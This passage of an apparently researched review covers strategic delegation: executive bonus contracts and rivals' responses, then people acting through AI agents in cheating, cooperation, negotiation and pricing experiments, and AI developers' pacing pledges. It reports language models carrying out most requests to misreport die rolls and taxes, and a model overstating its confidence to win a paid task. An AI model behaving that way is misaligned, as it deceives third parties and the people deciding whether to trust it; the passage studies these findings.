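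The rule may also have given boards a different strategic reason to change contracts. HKUST (2023) describes a model in which two companies compete for an investment opportunity, and each can get clues about the other's plans from how closely the rival executive's pay is tied to the share price. A board might then choose a contract partly for what it reveals, even if it doesn't want a more aggressive executive.

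### Whether rivals backed down

Revenue targets seem to affect how executives behave. Bloomfield found that companies were about ten times as likely to barely reach the minimum revenue for a bonus as to barely miss it. When a company added revenue-based pay, its production costs rose by about 5 percent relative to its assets. This happened before and after the rule, and in both types of industry.

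Bloomfield found no clear relation between a company's production and its rivals' revenue-based pay in general, but he found one when he counted only contracts covered by the rule. He reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of these contracts was associated with a 2.6 percent fall in production costs at a company that competes on quantity.

That figure appears to measure the difference between quantity and price competitors. Bloomfield's coefficients imply that costs among quantity competitors alone fell by only about 0.9 to 1.5 percent, depending on which other factors he controlled for. An advisor who used the larger number would overestimate how far rivals back down. Bloomfield also warned that companies choose their own contracts, so this part of the study does not establish cause and effect.

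### Pay that rises when rivals do well

Earlier research had found signs of contracts that soften competition. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied the pay of top executives at large American manufacturers in 1993 and 1994. Their theory predicts that companies that compete on price will reward an executive when rivals do well, especially if their products are close substitutes. Companies that compete on quantity should do the opposite or ignore rivals' results.

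In an industry with a typical number of large sellers, an executive's pay rose by about 4 cents for every extra $1,000 that the company's shareholders earned, and by about 16 cents for every extra $1,000 they would have earned if their shares had performed like the rivals'. In the most competitive industries, the second figure was about 33 cents. The published version, Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), also reports that pay rises with rivals' performance, and more so in more competitive industries.

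These results fit their model of price competition and contradict their model of quantity competition. But even in the price model, an executive's pay never depends more on the rival's performance than on their own company's. Aggarwal and Samwick's explanation is that executives often own shares in their company already, so their pay need not reward its success as much. Among executives with small holdings, pay did depend more on their own company's performance than on rivals', by a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that boards raise pay when the whole industry is doing well, because rivals might otherwise hire their executives away.

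Earlier studies also gave mixed results. Aggarwal and Samwick cite work on banks and Japanese firms in which pay rose with the industry's performance, and another study in which the result depended on whether researchers measured performance by accounting figures or share prices.

Kedia compared the two types of industry directly and, according to Bloomfield, found that pay depended more on a company's performance in industries with strategic complements than in industries with strategic substitutes. This could mean that quantity competitors shift some of the reward from profit to sales. The finding fits less easily with Aggarwal and Samwick's argument that price competitors weaken the link between pay and their own performance to avoid fierce competition. Bloomfield pointed out that both studies rely on correlations across companies or industries rather than an outside change like the disclosure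 rule.

Cunat and Guadalupe used outside changes in exchange rates and tariffs to study competition from imports. They found that more competition made executives' pay depend more on performance. Aggarwal and Samwick had earlier found a weaker link between pay and a company's own performance in more competitive industries. The newer result is harder to explain by lasting differences between industries.

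Owners may also want a gentler executive because they own part of the rival. Liang studied companies that came under common ownership when the asset manager BlackRock merged with Barclays Global Investors. After the merger, executives' pay rose when rivals with the same owner did well. The added weight on those rivals' performance was 48 to 172 percent of the weight on the performance of the executive's own company. Such an owner benefits directly from the rivals' profits, so she would want a gentle executive even if the rivals never learned about the contract.

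Many companies now reward executives for beating their rivals. Strategic Finance's *The effect of relative performance evaluations* reports that the share of companies doing this for top management rose from about 20 percent in 2006 to 65 percent. The average chief executive with such a contract can earn up to 75 percent of the previous year's pay from this reward. Economists usually explain these contracts as a way to avoid rewarding or punishing executives for luck that affects the whole industry, but the contracts also give executives a reason to hurt rivals.

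Some executives seem to respond to being paid for performance relative to rivals in ways that may not help their company's owners. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans found in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures* that companies with such contracts routinely release information that lowers rivals' share prices, sometimes naming the rivals. They seem to target the rivals whose losses would most increase the chief executive's pay. A lower share price for a rival does not by itself bring the owners any customers.

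### Bonuses for market share

The most openly aggressive contracts reward market share. Ritz found examples in reports that companies sent to shareholders in 2004. General Motors had tied bonuses partly to market share and described its targets as "very aggressive". Ford's bonus formula also included its worldwide market share. The investment banks Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among the factors in setting pay, and Merrill Lynch said in the same report that its pay programme served shareholder value.

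Ritz linked the carmakers' contracts to the discounts that were reducing their profits. In June 2005, General Motors was giving buyers an average of $7,032 off each vehicle and Toyota $4,022. He called his evidence suggestive but selective, though he found the same pattern in reports from other companies and earlier years.

It is also hard to reconcile with Bloomfield's findings. Ritz treated carmakers as quantity competitors because they have to build factories before they can sell cars. Two of Bloomfield's three methods class them as price competitors, for whom an aggressive manager would be a strategic mistake. The contracts also predate the disclosure rule, and Bloomfield thought pay plans published before the rule were not credible enough to influence rivals. If he is right on either point, General Motors and Ford probably had other reasons for rewarding market share, or were mistaken.

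### How much the owners gave up

A company that adds a revenue target usually keeps its other targets. It can choose a new bonus plan the following year or replace the chief executive. The disclosure rule makes it embarrassing to depart from a published plan, which may be enough of a commitment for a year's production decisions.

Bloomfield could not reliably measure how much of an executive's pay depended on revenue before the rule, so he recorded only whether there was a revenue target. A large sales bonus and a token one therefore count the same in his results. The companies that added such targets delegated in a mild and reversible way. An advisor could cite them as evidence that some owners accept a somewhat more aggressive agent, but those owners never had to decide whether the strategic gain was worth a permanent loss of control.

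## People and companies that act through AI agents

A person can make an AI agent more aggressive by typing a sentence or moving a slider, while a board that wants a more aggressive chief executive has to write a bonus plan and justify it to shareholders. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 experiments on what people ask of such agents and what the agents then do.

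In the first two studies, participants privately observed ten die rolls. Each reported roll earned them between 1 cent for a one and 6 cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | Share of participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
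| A program, with a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program, trained on example data that the participant picked | about 50% |
| A program, with a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The two studies had nearly 1,400 participants in total and gave very similar results. Participants had to delegate in the first study, while delegation was optional in the second and about half of those who could delegate did so.

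Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule to report every die roll of two as a six knows she is cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Similarly, an owner who tells her AI agent to maximise profit may end up with an agent that tells customers lies she would never have approved one by one. A loyal advisor should warn her of this before she gives the instruction.

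In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, at about the same rate for humans and machines. In this study and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 percent of these instructions in the die-roll study and 60 percent in the tax study.

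All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be different now. Köbis and colleagues also lowered the rates by adding warnings. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's own instructions. Bans this specific are hard to use in general, because a developer can't foresee every task in which a user might want to cheat.

Theories of strategic delegation assume that agents do what their contracts reward them for doing, and AI agents fit this assumption better than human agents do. But an obedient agent is a weak commitment, because it will also follow an instruction to give way.

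In another study, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. So some people do choose an AI agent because it is dishonest. But the task involved no rival who might have backed down, so they gained directly from the false reports.

### Contributing through an agent

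People sometimes behave better when they act through an agent. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every member could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 percent chance that they would all lose it.

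When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they picked one of five ready-made agents to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when they programmed their own, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance. But the programs people wrote were fairly generous. About 41 percent paid in more when the rest of the group was paying too little, and only 8 percent never paid anything.

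*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with less encouraging results. It studied 115 groups of four, and each group had to reach a target of 80 or face a 50 percent risk of losing everything. After playing once, the groups learned that they would play again, and people with agents could reprogram them before the second game.

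When members could pay only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups without them, averaging 92 units in the first game and 80 in the second. When members could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, groups with agents contributed no more than the others, and about half of them reached the target, compared with 91 percent of the groups that played in person.

Terrucha and colleagues blamed imprecise programming. A person playing directly can pay a bit more if the fund is slightly short near the end, but nobody could correct an agent during the game. These owners had not chosen aggressive agents, but many lost money because they had given up control.

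The agents' generosity is unlikely to be a strategic gain either, because people chose their programs before they could see what the others had done. Planning ahead may explain it better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe experiments by de Melo in which people acted more fairly through a machine than in person. They acted just as fairly when they only wrote down beforehand what they would do in each situation.

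The two lines of research are compatible, because cheating on a die roll always pays, whereas a selfish agent in the group game can leave its own principal with nothing. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question.

### Whether aggressive bargaining pays

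A firm that lets a language model bargain for it has to decide how capable a model to use, which company's model to choose and what to tell it. The experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treat these as three separate choices, and a firm that wants an aggressive agent could use any of them to get one.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of instructions, a competition among 253 people from more than 50 countries. Each person wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and all the agents ran on the same small model. Every agent then met every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job.

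In negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents got more and warm agents got less. But warm agents made deals more often, which was enough to put them ahead overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another.

The people who wrote warm instructions may also have been better negotiators in other ways, so warmth may not explain all of their agents' success. Vaccaro and colleagues also estimated the effect of each agent's manner without accounting for its opponent's. Their estimates therefore don't show whether opponents gave way to dominant agents, or how two dominant agents did against each other.

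Different models also show a trade-off between winning good terms and making a deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made few concessions as a seller. It took 72.6 percent of the available gain when it made a deal but closed only 91.7 percent of its negotiations, the lowest rate for any seller. OpenAI's o3 closed 95.6 percent. If Gemini could have matched that rate by conceding more, it would have gained overall as long as its share stayed above about 69.6 percent, so the deals it lost by being tough were worth only about three percentage points of its share.

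An aggressive instruction also works only if the agent sticks to it. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes simulated talks between a freight broker and trucking companies played by language models, whose personalities ranged from cooperative to hard-line. The hard-liners opened with extreme demands and had instructions to walk away in the eighth round if they had no deal.

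Hard-line models were among those that made the fewest deals and took the longest. They still made more deals than simple programs with the same settings, apparently because the models sometimes didn't follow the instruction to walk away. The broker also saved more money against the hard-line models than against the programs. An owner who counts on an AI agent to hold out may find that it gives in, and a rival who has dealt with the agent before may expect it to give in.

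### A market with real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers each got $100. They told the company's Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell, and how they wanted it to bargain. Their agents then traded with each other for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

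Some employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others asked them to bargain hard, for example by starting with very low offers. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what a seller got for it or what a buyer paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set.

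The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with Opus made about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike fetched $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

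The result about models is more reliable, because employees were assigned models at random but chose their own instructions. Aggressive instructions could also have had an effect too small to detect with only 69 people. The sellers and buyers were colleagues, who may have had less reason than competing firms to fight over a few dollars.

Users of the better model gained directly from its skill. A strategic gain was hardly possible, because the agents could learn about each other's instructions only from the messages they exchanged.

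The employees also had trouble judging how well their agents had done. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Owners in the Berlin experiment gave up aggressive contracts after seeing that they lost money, but owners of AI agents may find it harder to learn from experience if they can't tell a good result from a bad one.

### How the other side might respond

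An owner who chooses a model for its skill also gets its other tendencies, such as how much it cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports tests of 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models became more alike in competitive play, but how much they cooperated varied by developer and model generation. A rival who can identify the model may therefore be able to guess some of its behavior.

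The owner's instructions make the guess less reliable. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experimental market in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other.

People may also press harder when the other side uses an AI agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite March's review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, in which people tended to be more selfish when such players were present and could often exploit them. Many of those programs were much simpler than current AI agents, which may be harder to exploit.

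### Misleading one's own agent

The clearest case of a strategic gain from software agents comes from theory. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who compete through learning programs, such as advertisers whose programs bid for space on websites. Each user gives her program information that only she has, such as her production costs, and the programs then play the same game many times. In the long run, each program does at least about as well as it would have by always making the best single choice.

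A user may do better by not telling her own program the truth. The table restates Kolumbus and Nisan's main example for two firms competing in a market where the price is 120 minus their total output and each unit costs 60 to make.

| Costs that the owners enter | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both enter the true cost of 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Owner 1 enters 45, owner 2 enters 60 | 450 | 225 |
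| Both enter 48 | 288 | 288 |

If owner 1 enters a cost of 45, her program produces 30 units instead of 20, and the other program learns to cut back to 15. Understating the cost has the same effect as a bonus, so the profits are the same as with managers' bonuses of 15 and 12.

A manager's bonus brought no strategic gain if it was secret, but owner 1 can influence the rival's program without disclosing the false cost she entered, as long as she leaves it in place for long enough. The rival's program adjusts to how much her program produces in each round, not to the cost she entered.

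These programs also never punish a rival. Unlike many managers in the Berlin experiment, they cut back when that earns their owners more. But if the rival owner realises that the other has entered a false cost, she can do the same or switch to a program that retaliates.

Even in theory, neither owner can gain by misstating her costs if production costs nothing, because the programs in this model don't accept a cost below zero. The designer of an agent could use a similar restriction to keep owners out of the dilemma. A firm with much lower costs than its competitor can sometimes enter a cost so low that it drives the competitor out of the market, and it then earns more than if it had entered its true cost.

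In other games, both users can gain from misleading their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which one user gets 2 if both tell the truth. If both misstate their payoffs in the best way, she gets almost 3 and the other user gets almost 4, which is better for both. They also study a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. If only the first player misleads her agent, she can raise her average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3. If both players mislead their agents as well as they can, each gets the same payoff as if both had told the truth.

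Learning agents can reverse the usual advice about bidding. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding for herself does best to bid what the item is worth to her. Kolumbus and Nisan found in a companion paper that users of learning agents have reason to misstate that value to their agents in such auctions. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid and people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best to tell their agents the true value.

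These results come from proofs and simulations with fairly simple programs. A language model might detect what a rival was doing and respond differently. An advisor would therefore need to know the kind of software the rival uses as well as the kind of market.

Some programs also become less aggressive without anyone asking them to. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which pricing programs that each pursued their own profit learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations that adopted algorithmic pricing from 2017. One explanation is that the programs don't experiment enough. In a model of trading, random bad results can teach a program to avoid aggressive trades, so it never learns that they might have been profitable. An owner who introduced an aggressive agent into such a market could set off a price war that hurt her own firm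 but benefited buyers.

### Asking an AI whether to delegate

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI advisor would recommend that its principal give control to an agent that competes harder than the principal would. The closest is probably *The Confidence Game* (2026), in which an AI agent reports its confidence about a task and a user then decides whether to delegate the task to it. The agent earns a fee if the user delegates.

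In the experiment, a language model was told its true chance of success and could choose what to report. The theory predicts that in some cases the agent will always claim high confidence, even when its chance is low. In those cases, the model claimed high confidence about 72 percent of the time when its chance was low.

That model recommended itself for a paid job, so it wasn't a loyal advisor. The result is still a reason to be careful about asking an AI agent whether to hire it. A company that sells both the advisor and the agent would have a similar conflict of interest.

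Experimenters could test this more directly by describing Potters and Yang's two cases to an AI advisor and seeing whether it recommends an aggressive agent for firms that set quantities and a gentle one for firms that set prices. They could then tell it that the rival had the same advisor, or that the owner could never reverse the decision, and see whether its advice changed.

### What AI developers have done

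AI developers also hand work to AI agents, and they have far more at stake than the participants in these experiments. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

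The figure is evidence of a direct gain from using Claude. It gives no reason to think that Anthropic chose Claude because it would race harder than the company's own researchers, or that any rival slowed down in response. People still supervise the work, so Anthropic has not given up control of it.

Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy that took effect in February, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

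A loyal advisor might well have recommended this change to a company that cared mainly about staying ahead, since a company that pauses alone falls behind, as in Greenblatt's example. But a rival's advisor could recommend the same, and then neither company would pause, even if both would prefer that everyone did. The change shows that a developer considered its rivals when deciding how much restraint it could exercise, but not that it wanted a more aggressive agent.

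In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged that the company would match the commitment on evaluators.

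So a competitor followed one company's restraint with a similar promise, as one would expect if their choices were strategic complements. But this is a single case, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to accept evaluators. The matching pledge also concerned outside scrutiny, and a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. If the evaluators can tell outsiders what they find, though, they could help with a later agreement on pace by letting each company check whether the other was keeping to it.
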